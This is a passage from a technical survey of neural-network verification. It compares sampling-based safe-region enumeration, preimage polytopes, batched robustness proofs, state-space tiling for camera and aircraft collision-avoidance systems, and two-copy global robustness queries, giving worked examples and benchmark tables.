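DeepSafe fixes its regions before analysing the network. Another approach starts with a property's whole input domain and divides it where the network's behaviour changes, leaving large boxes where the behaviour is uniform. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the exact version of this task, called AllDNN-Verification, as finding all the inputs in a given domain at which a given property of a network holds.

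Finding the exact set of safe inputs is at least as hard as measuring how much of the domain is safe, because anyone who has the full set can measure it. That measurement is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists do not expect a fast algorithm for such problems. Marzari and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee even an answer within a constant factor of the true value.

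The approximate method, ε-ProVe, replaces proof with sampling. It adds an output to the network that is negative exactly when the property fails. For example, if the score of "turn left" must exceed that of "turn right", the new output is the score of "turn left" minus that of "turn right". The method then takes a box and runs the network on n random inputs from it. It marks the box as safe if the new output is never negative on these samples, and as unsafe if it is negative on all of them. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two along one coordinate and tests each part. It stops cutting at a minimum side length ε and leaves any box that is still undecided out of the result.

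A box marked safe may still contain violations. If less than a fraction p of the box is safe, each random input passes with probability below p, and all n inputs pass with probability below p^n. Marzari and colleagues use n = 3,500 and p = 0.995, which makes p^n about 2.4 × 10^−8. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance that any marked box is more than 0.5% unsafe is below 0.1%.

For one two-input network, an exact counting method found no violations in 250 of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe marked safe. The other two boxes were 0.031% and 0.0488% unsafe.

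In two dimensions, half a per cent of a box has the same area as a square with 7% of the box's side length. In five dimensions, it has the same volume as a cube with 35% of the side length, and in 22 dimensions, a cube with 79%. A bound on the unsafe share of the volume is therefore much weaker than a certificate, especially when there are many inputs.

Each share in the table is a percentage of the property's own domain, which may be a small part of the input space. The reference is an exact count for the two-input networks and an estimate from a million random inputs for the others.

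| Network | Inputs | Boxes marked safe | Share covered | Reference share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Another small test network | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Another robot navigation network | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |

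The exact count for the first network took 234 minutes. On another ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe marked the entire domain safe as a single box in 0.4 seconds, and a conventional verifier confirmed that the property held throughout.

A few hundred boxes are enough in 22 dimensions because most cuts involve only some of the coordinates. Each box in the experiments results from at most 18 cuts, so it still spans the full range of at least four inputs. The number of boxes and the running time depend heavily on where the cuts are made. For the ACAS Xu network in the table, the best rule was to choose the cut that most cleanly separated the safe samples from the unsafe ones. Choosing the coordinate at random produced more than 22,000 boxes and took over four minutes.

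The paper also proves a bound on how much of the safe set the method finds. If the safe set splits into boxes whose sides are all at least wε long, for some whole number w, ε-ProVe covers at least a share

((w − 2)/w)^d

of it, with high confidence. With w = 10, this is 64% in two dimensions, 33% in five and 0.7% in 22.

The theorem also requires p > 1 − ε^d, which the experiments on larger networks can meet only with an ε too large to be useful. With p = 0.995 and five inputs, ε would have to be above 0.34. A box inside [0,1]^5 can then be at most two such lengths wide, so w is at most 2 and the formula gives no guarantee. Reaching w = 10 would require ε to be at most 0.1. With 10,000 boxes, that would take about 1.6 million samples per box for five inputs and about 10^23 for 22 inputs. The evidence that ε-ProVe misses little of the safe set on these networks therefore comes from the comparison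 with the reference shares. That comparison is good evidence for the networks tested but does not guarantee the same result for others.

ε-ProVe lowers the cost of each region, because running a network 3,500 times is much cheaper than a proof, and it also needs fewer regions than a uniform grid. It pays for the first saving by giving up certainty inside each box. Verifiers can use the same kind of splitting with real proofs, and on aircraft networks they have split entire domains in this way.

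### Regions with slanted faces

Boxes fit badly against a slanted boundary. Near a diagonal boundary in the plane, covering the inputs at distance 0.01 already took at least 70 certified squares, even though the region on each side was a single triangle. A verifier that can describe the triangle directly needs only one region.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds such regions for a chosen output. The set of all inputs that lead to that output is called its preimage. For a driving network, the preimage of "turn left" is the set of car positions at which the network turns left. PREMAP approximates the part of the preimage inside a chosen input box with polytopes that do not overlap. It can also approximate from outside, but only an inner approximation consists of safe regions.

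Inside a given box, PREMAP finds a linear lower bound a·x + b on the margin of the chosen output that holds for every x. All inputs in the box with a·x + b ≥ 0 therefore belong to the preimage, and they form a polytope with one slanted face.

For example, take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and suppose the margin is max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.25. The preimage is the triangle where x₁ exceeds x₂ by at least 0.25. Since max(0, z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, each value of α gives a valid lower bound on the margin. With α = 0.5, the bound is positive only where x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.5, which certifies 44% of the triangle. Setting α = 1 certifies the whole triangle, and α = 0 certifies none of it. PREMAP adjusts such parameters to maximize the certified volume, whereas an ordinary robustness verifier adjusts them to raise the bound at the worst input.

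One linear bound is rarely enough for a real network, so PREMAP picks the part of the input box where the polytope misses the most of the preimage, splits it in two, and computes a tighter bound on each half. It can split along an input coordinate or on whether a ReLU unit is active. Splitting on whether a ReLU unit is active removes the approximation error for that unit, because the unit is linear on each side of the split.

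The table shows the results for inner approximations with cuts along input coordinates. VCAS is another aircraft collision-avoidance system, Cartpole is a simulated cart that balances a pole, and Dubinsrejoin is another simulated control task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues aimed to cover 90% of the preimage for the parking and aircraft tasks and 75% for the others.

| Task | Polytopes | Share of preimage | Time |
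|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking, 2 inputs (average) | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| VCAS (average) | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Cartpole, angular velocity −2 to −1 | 25 | 76.6% | 13.3 s |
| Cartpole, angular velocity −2 to 0 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, one input from −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 75.1% | 183 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, same input from −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |

An exact method finds every piece of the preimage on which the network is linear. It needed an average of 13 polytopes and 53 minutes for parking, and 131 polytopes and 106 minutes for VCAS. Leaving out a few per cent of the preimage considerably reduced both the number of regions and the time.

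Zhang, Wang and colleagues observe that the number of polytopes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input region, but they widened only one coordinate in these tests. Widening one Dubinsrejoin input coordinate threefold multiplied the number by about three. If each of d coordinates had the same effect, widening all of them threefold would multiply the number by about 3^d. The number also rose steeply for Dubinsrejoin as the target approached 100%, as one would expect when flat-sided regions have to follow a boundary with many bends.

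The polytopes are proved, but the stated shares are estimated from random inputs. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) add confidence intervals for these estimates in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. With 2,000 samples, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

Their version of the method, PREMAP2, also handles images. Images have so many pixels that cutting along them would be impractical, so PREMAP2 cuts only on ReLU units. It chooses units where the linear bound is loosest and passes the consequences of each cut back to earlier layers, which tightens their bounds too. In the image experiments, each region was defined by letting the pixels in a rectangular patch take any colour, as if someone had put a sticker there, while the rest of the image stayed fixed. The patches measured from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels and were placed at random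 in traffic sign, house number and CIFAR-10 images.

Runs stopped when the polytopes filled 90% of the preimage or after ten minutes. Björklund and colleagues report that, among the non-trivial cases, three times as many runs finished in time with PREMAP2 as with the original PREMAP. On the control tasks, PREMAP2 was at least ten times as fast.

One polytope can replace a very large number of certified balls. A patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels has 27 free values, and covering all its patterns with L-infinity balls of radius 8/255 would take 16^27, or about 10^32, balls. If the network gives every pattern the same label, one polytope can be enough. But 27 free values are less than 1% of the 3,072 in the photograph, and the patch region has no volume in the full box because every other value is fixed. Slanted faces reduce the number of regions where a network's behaviour is simple, but the image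 experiments apply this to a thin slice around one photograph at a time.

### Verifying many balls together

A third way to reduce computation is to share work between the proofs for different balls, leaving the balls unchanged. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) addresses the common practice of judging a network by the certified balls around a test set, which helps designers compare networks but takes many hours.

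The verifier BaVerLy groups balls for which the network does similar calculations. It analyses each ball separately up to a chosen layer and then continues with a small batch of them together, because images of the same class become more alike in later layers. Merging the balls at the input would not work, since even the closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart in L-infinity distance, and a region containing both balls would include many inputs that belong to neither.

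BaVerLy chooses the batches by running the network on the centre of each ball and recording which ReLU units are active. If a unit is active for one centre and inactive for another, putting their balls in the same batch forces the verifier to consider both cases. BaVerLy therefore groups balls whose centres have few such differences. It also learns during the run which batch sizes lead to the most proofs per second.

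If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the batch is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies the ball containing the possible counterexample. BaVerLy verifies that ball on its own and continues with the others, reusing its earlier calculations. It eventually determines whether each ball is robust, as one-by-one verification with the same underlying method would.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tested BaVerLy on sets of 100 MNIST or CIFAR-10 images from one class. On average, it was 2.3 times as fast as one-by-one verification. In the best case, an MNIST network with a radius of 0.03, it reduced the time from 23.6 hours to 5.75 hours. Larger sets helped because they contain more images that resemble each other. At a radius of 0.00001, the time per ball fell by up to a factor of four when the set grew from 10 images to 1,000.

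An earlier technique, shared certificates, uses proofs for training images to prepare templates in the network's intermediate layers. When the analysis of a new ball fits inside a template, the proof can stop early. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report a speed-up of at most 1.21 times for this technique, and preparing the templates takes hours. It also relies on incomplete verification. On one MNIST network at radius 0.1, this kind of verification certified 56 of 88 balls, while BaVerLy established that 69 were robust.

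These methods reduce the time needed to certify each ball, but not the number of balls. At BaVerLy's best rate, certifying balls around all 60,000 MNIST training images would take about five months instead of 19 on the same machine. At a radius of 0.03, those balls would still fill less than 10^−953 of the box.

### Joining certificates that overlap

If two certified balls share an input, they must have the same label, so the classifier is constant on their union. An input near the edge of one ball may then have a larger robust neighbourhood than either certificate alone guarantees, because its neighbourhood can extend into the other ball.

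When two certified L2 balls of radius r have centres 2a apart, with a < r, each certificate alone guarantees a robust radius of r − a at the midpoint between the centres. Their union contains a larger ball around that midpoint, with radius √(r² − a²). With r = 1 and a = 0.5, combining the certificates raises the guaranteed radius from 0.5 to 0.87. Neither radius depends on the input dimension, so the gain at the midpoint is the same for photographs as for points in a plane.

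More generally, if certified balls cover every input within distance r of a connected set S, all of S is robust at radius r, whatever the size of the individual balls. The earlier argument needed certificates of radius 2r around centres whose balls of radius r cover S. Joining balls allows smaller certificates, but they have to cover every input within r of S, not just S itself.

Joining certified balls adds no inputs to their union, so it does not shrink the uncertified gap. It also requires balls that overlap. No two MNIST test images are closer than 0.33 in L-infinity distance, so balls around them with a radius below 0.165 never meet. At the usual radius of 0.1, there are no overlapping balls to join unless someone certifies additional ones between the images.

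Guaranteeing a radius larger than r around one input takes many certificates of radius r. In d dimensions, if there are d or fewer L2 balls of radius r, some direction from the input is at least 90 degrees from the direction of every ball's centre. Any point further than r from the input in that direction lies outside all the balls, so at least d + 1 balls are needed, or 785 for MNIST. In the L-infinity norm, the larger region is a cube with sides longer than 2r. If it lies inside the input box, all 2^d of its corners need certificates, and no two corners are close enough to share one. For MNIST, that means about 10^236 certificates for a single image.

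## Complete tilings of systems with few dimensions

A tiling divides a space into finitely many tiles without gaps, so a property proved on every tile holds throughout the space. Tiling can certify a whole space where collections of certified balls fail to, if the system has only a few variables and the property does not require a constant label.

### From camera positions to images

The space of possible images has too many dimensions to tile directly, but sometimes a few values that describe the scene determine every pixel. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, use such values to bound the error of a network that estimates some quantity from an image. Their algorithm, Tiler, divides the possible lists of these values, called states, instead of the possible images. An image is feasible if some state can produce it.

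In one case study, a simulated camera looks along a straight road from a fixed height. The state has two variables, the camera's sideways offset from the centre line and its viewing angle. The offset runs from −40 to 40 units, where one unit is roughly 5 centimetres, and the angle runs from −60 to 60 degrees. The network receives a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels and estimates both variables. Covering the space of all possible grey images of that size with balls of L-infinity radius 0.1 would take about 10^716 balls.

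Tiler has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into tiles. In the study, each tile measures 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, which gives 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles.
2. For each tile, find the range [l, u] of the true value. For the offset, this is simply the tile's own range of offsets.
3. Find an image box, meaning a range for each pixel, that contains every image the states in the tile can produce.
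4. Use a verifier to find a range [l′, u′] that contains every output of the network on the image box.
5. Compute the error bound e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose a tile contains the offsets from 10 to 10.1, and the network's estimates on the tile's image box lie between 9.8 and 10.4. The error is then at most 0.4, because the worst case is an estimate of 10.4 when the true offset is 10. The largest bound over all tiles holds for every feasible image.

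Step 3 needs an exact model of the camera. In the study, a ray from each pixel meets either the black sky or the road. As the camera moves within a tile, the point where a ray meets the road sweeps over a small region, and the brightest and darkest values in that region give the pixel's range. Brightness depends only on position across the road, so Tiler can find this range by checking a few extreme camera positions.

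The error bounds are sound under four conditions. Every feasible image must come from at least one tile. If several states produce the same image, the true value for each of them must lie in the range [l, u] of some tile that produces the image. Each image box must contain all the images from its tile, and each output range must contain all the outputs on its box. The condition on shared images matters because a network gives only one output per image. If two camera positions 3 units apart produced identical images, the network would be wrong by at least 1.5 units for one of them, and the bound must include that error.

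### What the road study proved

For each tile, the verifier solved four optimisation problems to find the minimum and maximum of each of the two outputs. Solving all 3.84 million problems took about 15 hours on 40 CPUs, or just over half a CPU-second each.

| Quantity | Range | Proved maximum error | Largest error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 80 units | 12.66 units | 9.12 units |
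| Angle | 120° | 7.13° | 4.08° |

The network's true maximum offset error therefore lies between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or about 46 to 63 centimetres. That is large for a camera that moves within a range of four metres, but Yang and Rinard proved that the error is below 2.65 units, about 13 centimetres, for 99% of the states. Most tiles with large bounds also had large sampled errors, so those bounds are mostly due to the network's actual errors rather than a loose proof.

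The decision boundary is not a problem in this study because the network outputs numbers, which can vary within a tile without invalidating the proof as long as the error stays small. Tiler can also handle classifiers, but it cannot prove that one label is correct throughout a tile where the true label changes.

### Tile size and the number of variables

Yang and Rinard repeated the study with tile sides of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Smaller tiles gave tighter bounds because they reduce two sources of looseness. First, Tiler compares ranges rather than individual values, so even a perfect network gets an error bound equal to the tile's width. Second, the image box contains images that the camera cannot produce, and the network may be inaccurate on them.

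Computing time was lowest for tiles with a side of 0.2. Smaller tiles increased the total time because there were more problems to solve, since halving the side quadruples the number of tiles. Larger tiles increased it because each problem became much harder, as more ReLU units can switch within a larger image box.

Tiler's running time depends mainly on the number of state variables, not on the number of pixels. If the camera's height could also vary, and we cut its range into 800 intervals, the number of tiles would rise to 768 million and the running time would rise from 15 hours to 500 days on the same 40 CPUs. A fourth variable with 800 intervals, such as the brightness of the daylight, would bring the time to about 1,100 years. These figures optimistically assume that the time per tile stays the same, even though each image box would have to contain more varied images. With only 10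 intervals for each new variable, the total would be about two months at the same speed, but the bounds would be looser.

### Which images the guarantee covers

Users would want to know whether the guarantee applies to a new image. Yang and Rinard know of no computationally tractable way to decide whether an arbitrary image is feasible in their study, meaning that the camera could have taken it. They can easily check whether the image lies in one of the image boxes. If it does, the network's estimate is within that box's error bound of the true values in the corresponding tile. But the image may still be infeasible, because a box lets every pixel vary separately, whereas a moving camera changes the pixels together.

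The boxes also have no volume in the space of 1,024-pixel images, even though the tiling covers every camera position. The upper half of every feasible image is black sky, so all 512 pixels there are exactly 0 in every box. An image with a single grey pixel in the sky is therefore outside all 960,000 boxes.

### Aircraft collision avoidance: asking for the right advisory

Collision-avoidance networks take state variables as inputs, so a verifier needs no camera model. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) studies VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to prevent a near mid-air collision. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

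Julian and colleagues call an advisory "safeable" if it is already safe or if a later advisory that strengthens or reverses it can still prevent a near collision. If the network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that starts in a safeable state never leads to a near collision. They therefore looked for inputs at which the network gives an unsafeable advisory even though a safeable one exists. They computed the regions where such an error could occur, approximated the regions' curved edges with straight lines, and cut these regions, rather than the whole input space, into slices that Reluplex could handle.

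Reluplex answered 42,032 queries in 11 hours on nine parallel threads and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them (about 9.4%), so the network was not proved safe. Some counterexamples revealed real faults, such as "clear of conflict" advisories shortly before a collision. Many others lay where the network switches from one advisory to another. In one example, the regions where "climb" and "descend" are unsafeable meet at a single point, so the network would have to switch exactly there. Julian and colleagues conclude that no neural network can meet such a strict requirement in every situation.

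### Aircraft collision avoidance: following every possible encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, avoid this problem by judging the outcome of an encounter instead of each advisory. They tile the input space and determine which advisories the network could give within each tile. A tile that contains a decision boundary gets more than one advisory, and the rest of the analysis allows for all of them.

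They applied the method to VerticalCAS and to HorizontalCAS, a similar system that advises turns. Both are simplified systems inspired by early versions of the real ones.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per network | 3 | 3 |
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Tiles | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Time for the queries | 5.54 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |

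The VerticalCAS inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer divided these into 380, 43 and 40 intervals, with finer altitude intervals where the aircraft are close. Each query asks whether one advisory can occur in one tile. The tiles are so small that a query took less than half a millisecond on average, whereas Reluplex took about four hours for a single ball of radius 0.1 on an ACAS Xu network.

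The next stage starts with all the tiles in which an encounter can begin. For each of these tiles and each advisory possible there, it computes a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later, and marks every tile that overlaps this region as reachable. It then repeats the step from the newly reachable tiles, and also adds tiles at the edge of the sensing range, because an intruder may appear there at any time. If the set of reachable tiles stops changing without including a near collision, the system is safe for all future time, as long as the aircraft move as assumed.

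In every reachable tile for VerticalCAS, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The set of reachable tiles stopped changing 29 seconds later. This proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot follows each climb or descend advisory with one exact acceleration. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the acceleration to differ by up to 5 feet per second squared, the proof still succeeded, with 101 feet of separation. At 6 feet per second squared, the separation fell to 12 feet and the proof failed.

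The first version of the system also failed when the pilot responded three seconds late. The network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older advisory, so near collisions became reachable. Adding a rule that prevents a second reversal restored the proof.

HorizontalCAS was more fragile. With both aircraft at fixed speeds and exact turn rates, the proof guaranteed 1,046 feet of separation, but it failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. With networks retrained to alert more often, the proof still held for a deviation of 0.2 degrees per second. When the two aircraft had the same speed, the method could not prove safety. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that an intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the other aircraft can chase it into a near collision.

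A failed proof does not show that the aircraft would collide. The computation treats every state in a reachable tile as reachable, even if only a corner of the tile is, and these errors can add up over many steps. It also includes every possible sequence of movements, however improbable. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that a system would therefore count as unsafe because of an acceleration pattern that pilots are very unlikely to follow.

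HorizontalCAS needs only three inputs because Julian and Kochenderfer fixed some of the others. If both speeds could vary, and we cut each into 40 intervals, the 227 CPU-hours would become about 363,000, or 41 years on one CPU.

### Splitting only where the proof needs it

Checking a uniform grid takes as much computation in easy parts of the space as in hard ones. ReluVal, the verifier that answered the aircraft queries, can also start with a large box and split it only where a proof fails. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) explains the method with a small network that has two inputs, x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. One hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, the other x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 20.

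The simplest method tracks only the range of each unit. The first unit lies between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so the method bounds the output between 0 and 22, which is too loose to prove the property. The output can't reach 22, because x and y would have to be at their maximum in one unit and at their minimum in the other. Cutting the range of y at 3 gives bounds of 2 to 16 for the lower half and 6 to 20 for the upper half, which together prove the property. ReluVal also keeps the formulas where it can. Here they simplify to x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, so ReluVal needs no cut.

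When ReluVal has to make a cut, it chooses the input that seems to influence the output most, given the width of its range. If the output can only rise or only fall as some input increases, checking the two ends of that input's range is enough. If neither idea helps, the number of boxes grows quickly. Cutting the range of each of d inputs into n equal parts divides the error bound by n but creates n^d boxes. Halving the error bound this way takes 32 boxes for the five ACAS Xu inputs and about 10^236 for an MNIST image.

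On ACAS Xu, ReluVal took about four hours to prove that all 45 networks keep the "clear of conflict" score below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex had not finished after more than five days. All five inputs vary in this property, but only within a box that covers about 0.02% of the full input range. Another property lets all five inputs vary over their full ranges and requires that one network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. ReluVal finished this check in 9,240 seconds, but the published table lists the time and not the result, so the search may have stopped at a counterexample before it covered the full input range.

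ReluVal can locate errors precisely by splitting the input region until the pieces reach a chosen size. In one test that varied only the distance to the intruder, it produced 262,144 pieces and found violations only beyond 6,402 feet. The same resolution in all five inputs would give about 10^27 boxes if no larger box could be settled without splitting it.

In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that dividing the input space becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. Their next verifier, Neurify, instead splits selected ReLU units into active and inactive cases. On ACAS Xu, it was about 20 times as fast as ReluVal on average. It settled all 178 checks, each within an hour, proving 141 and finding violations in 37. The strong-turn query took 564 seconds.

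Neurify also ran on networks with many more inputs, but only on regions around given examples. For a driving network with 30,000 inputs, it tried to prove that the steering angle would change by less than 30 degrees. It proved this for 5 of 10 images when every pixel value could change by up to 1, for one image when the limit was 2, and for none when it was 5. Splitting on units removes the exponential dependence on the number of inputs, but it did not enable Neurify to prove the property over large regions of image space. None of the complete divisions by these verifiers has more than five free inputs.

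### A grid check for a controller

An engineer who knows a function's Lipschitz constant can check a whole tile by evaluating the function once, at the tile's centre. The argument used to derive a certified ball from a classifier's margin also works for a controller.

Suppose a controller should bring a system to a target state. The engineer chooses a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and wants to prove that V decreases at every step. Let D(x) be the value of V after one step from state x, minus V(x). If D has Lipschitz constant L, and a tile reaches at most a distance r from its centre c, then

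D(c) < −Lr

proves that D is negative throughout the tile.

In a simple example, two state variables range from −1 to 1, the target is (0, 0), and each step halves both variables. If V is the larger of their absolute values, then D(x) is −V(x)/2 and L is 1/2 in the L-infinity norm. With r = 0.01, the grid has 100 × 100 = 10,000 tiles. All pass except the four that touch the target, so the check proves that the system always reaches a square of side 0.04 around the target. A finer grid cannot remove this gap, because D shrinks to zero at the target and the check always needs some margin.

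A loose Lipschitz constant requires many more tiles. If the engineer could prove only that L is at most 5, leaving the same small square unchecked would require r = 0.002 and 250,000 tiles, 25 times as many as with the exact constant. With six state variables, the exact constant would require 10^12 tiles and the loose one about 16,000 times as many.

### Tiling the inputs of an image generator

Tiler needs an exact formula for the camera image, which is rarely available for real scenes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images a system might encounter. A common substitute is a second neural network trained to produce images from states. *Generate and Verify* (2020) joins such a generator to a perception network, so that a verifier can check a whole interval of states and, if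 the proof fails, produce the image that causes the error.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues used this approach for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The controller takes an 8-by-16-pixel image from a camera on the wing, estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line, and chooses a steering angle. The generator takes these two state variables and two latent variables, which account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128.

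Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the distance and the heading into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 tiles of about 17 centimetres by half a degree. Dividing each pixel's range into 128 intervals instead would give about 10^270 tiles. For each tile, a verifier found the smallest and largest possible steering angles over all the states in the tile and all the allowed latent values. They then followed the aircraft from tile to tile, as in the collision-avoidance proofs.

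This proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it also reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

Both statements apply only to images that the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. At first it often produced faulty images when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1, so they restricted both latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the latent space from the proof. They report that this hardly changed how well the generator reproduced the training images.

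To measure that quality, they computed the L2 distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This exposed a serious fault in an alternative generator, which left out large parts of the dashed centre line. A verifier could have correctly completed the same proof with that generator, but the proof would have applied to the wrong images.

Even the better generator rarely reproduces a training image exactly, so the proof does not strictly cover the generator's training images. Covering them would require a proof for every image within some distance of a generated one. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave such a proof to future work, along with other weather and times of day. The distances are also measured only to training images, and the generator can match those closely while being unable to produce an image of a wet runway.

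More recent work tries to make the image sets tighter. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that latent variables make generated images diverse, while verification needs a small set of realistic ones. It uses a deterministic model that generates one image per state, which makes the proof easier but leaves out variation that the state does not determine. When a set of starting states is too large for a proof, the method runs a few simulations and splits the set along the variable that most separates the controller's actions.

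*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the latent variables. It divides the starting states into a uniform grid and first simulates many states and latent values in each tile to look for failures. It combines this search with proofs that follow the system forwards and backwards in time, and refines the tiles adaptively. These techniques can settle more tiles, but the number of tiles in a uniform grid still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

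## Methods that do not tile: whole-domain queries and certificates on arrival

The exponential count applies to proofs that go ball by ball or tile by tile. A verifier with access to the network's weights can instead check the whole domain in a single query. A known Lipschitz constant also makes it possible to certify each input when it arrives. Neither method needs a cover, though high dimensionality can still cause problems for both.

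### One query with two copies

Confidence-based global robustness is a property of pairs of inputs, since it forbids a different label within distance r of any confidently classified input. To check it, a verifier joins two identical copies of the network into one larger network. The first copy receives x and the second receives x′. For each pair of different labels A and B, the verifier then looks for inputs such that

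- x and x′ both lie in the domain,
- no coordinate of x differs from the same coordinate of x′ by more than r,
- the first copy gives label A with confidence above κ, and
- the second copy gives label B.

If the search fails for every A and B, the property holds on the whole domain. A network with five labels needs 20 searches, and one with ten labels needs 90. The technique, called self-composition, comes from program verification, where it can prove, for example, that a program does not leak secret data.

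The whole-domain query is much harder than a local one. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU units, so the number of combinations of active and inactive units rises from 2^300 to 2^600. Far more units can also switch when the input can be anywhere in the domain.

Confidence adds a further difficulty, because softmax uses exponentials and most verifiers handle only functions made of linear pieces. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues replaced softmax with a linear approximation and ran the query on an existing verifier, Marabou. The error of that approximation grows with the number of labels and reaches 0.40 for five. Their 2026 method avoids softmax. If label A has confidence above κ, its score must exceed every other score by more than

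ln(κ/(1 − κ)),

which is 2.2 for κ = 0.9. With two labels, this condition is equivalent to the original one. With five, an input can satisfy it at a confidence of only about 0.69, when the four other scores are equal. The verifier then checks more pairs than it has to. Its proofs remain valid, but it may fail to prove a property that holds.

### Tracking the difference between the copies

Analysing the two copies separately discards the most useful fact about them, that their inputs are close. Suppose a ReLU unit receives x in one copy and x′ in the other, both between −1 and 1 and at most 0.1 apart. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so separate analysis shows only that the outputs differ by at most 1. But a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so they actually differ by at most 0.1. A verifier can keep this information by carrying bounds on the difference from layer to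 layer.

The 2026 verifier by Athavale and colleagues, called TwoSafe, does this by describing each pair of inputs with a shared part and two separate parts. For a coordinate between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, it writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared number a moves both inputs across the domain together, while b and c move them apart by at most 0.1. Every allowed pair has such a description, and no other pair does. TwoSafe passes this description through both copies at once, replacing each ReLU that might switch with a linear band, and finally checks whether the resulting bounds allow two different labels at the required confidence.

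### Results for confidence-based robustness

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe with a limit of two hours per query. The table lists some of the results under the original definition, which requires confidence at one of the two inputs, and under the symmetric definition, which requires it at both. The radius r is in each network's own input units.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | r | κ | Confidence at one input | Confidence at both |
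|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.5 s | Proved, 2.0 s |
| Particle detection | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timed out | Proved, 58 s |
| Particle detection | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 s | Proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
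| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timed out | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |

The 2024 method, originally evaluated only on networks with up to 15 ReLU units, solved the bar exam network in about two seconds. On the three larger networks, it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples.

The activity-recognition network is the best evidence that a domain-wide proof doesn't need a cover. It uses 561 sensor measurements, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, to classify a person's activity, such as walking or standing. At r = 0.01, which is 1/200 of each measurement's range, covering the input box would take 100^561, or 10^1122, balls. TwoSafe proved the symmetric property at κ = 0.9 in 11 seconds without dividing the box.

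That success depends on the network and the threshold. The developers had trained this network with a penalty on large weights, which has also helped with other verification tasks. At the same radius, TwoSafe settled neither version of the property for κ = 0.7 or 0.8. A lower threshold leaves more pairs to rule out, and some of them may be real violations, like the one TwoSafe found at 0.6.

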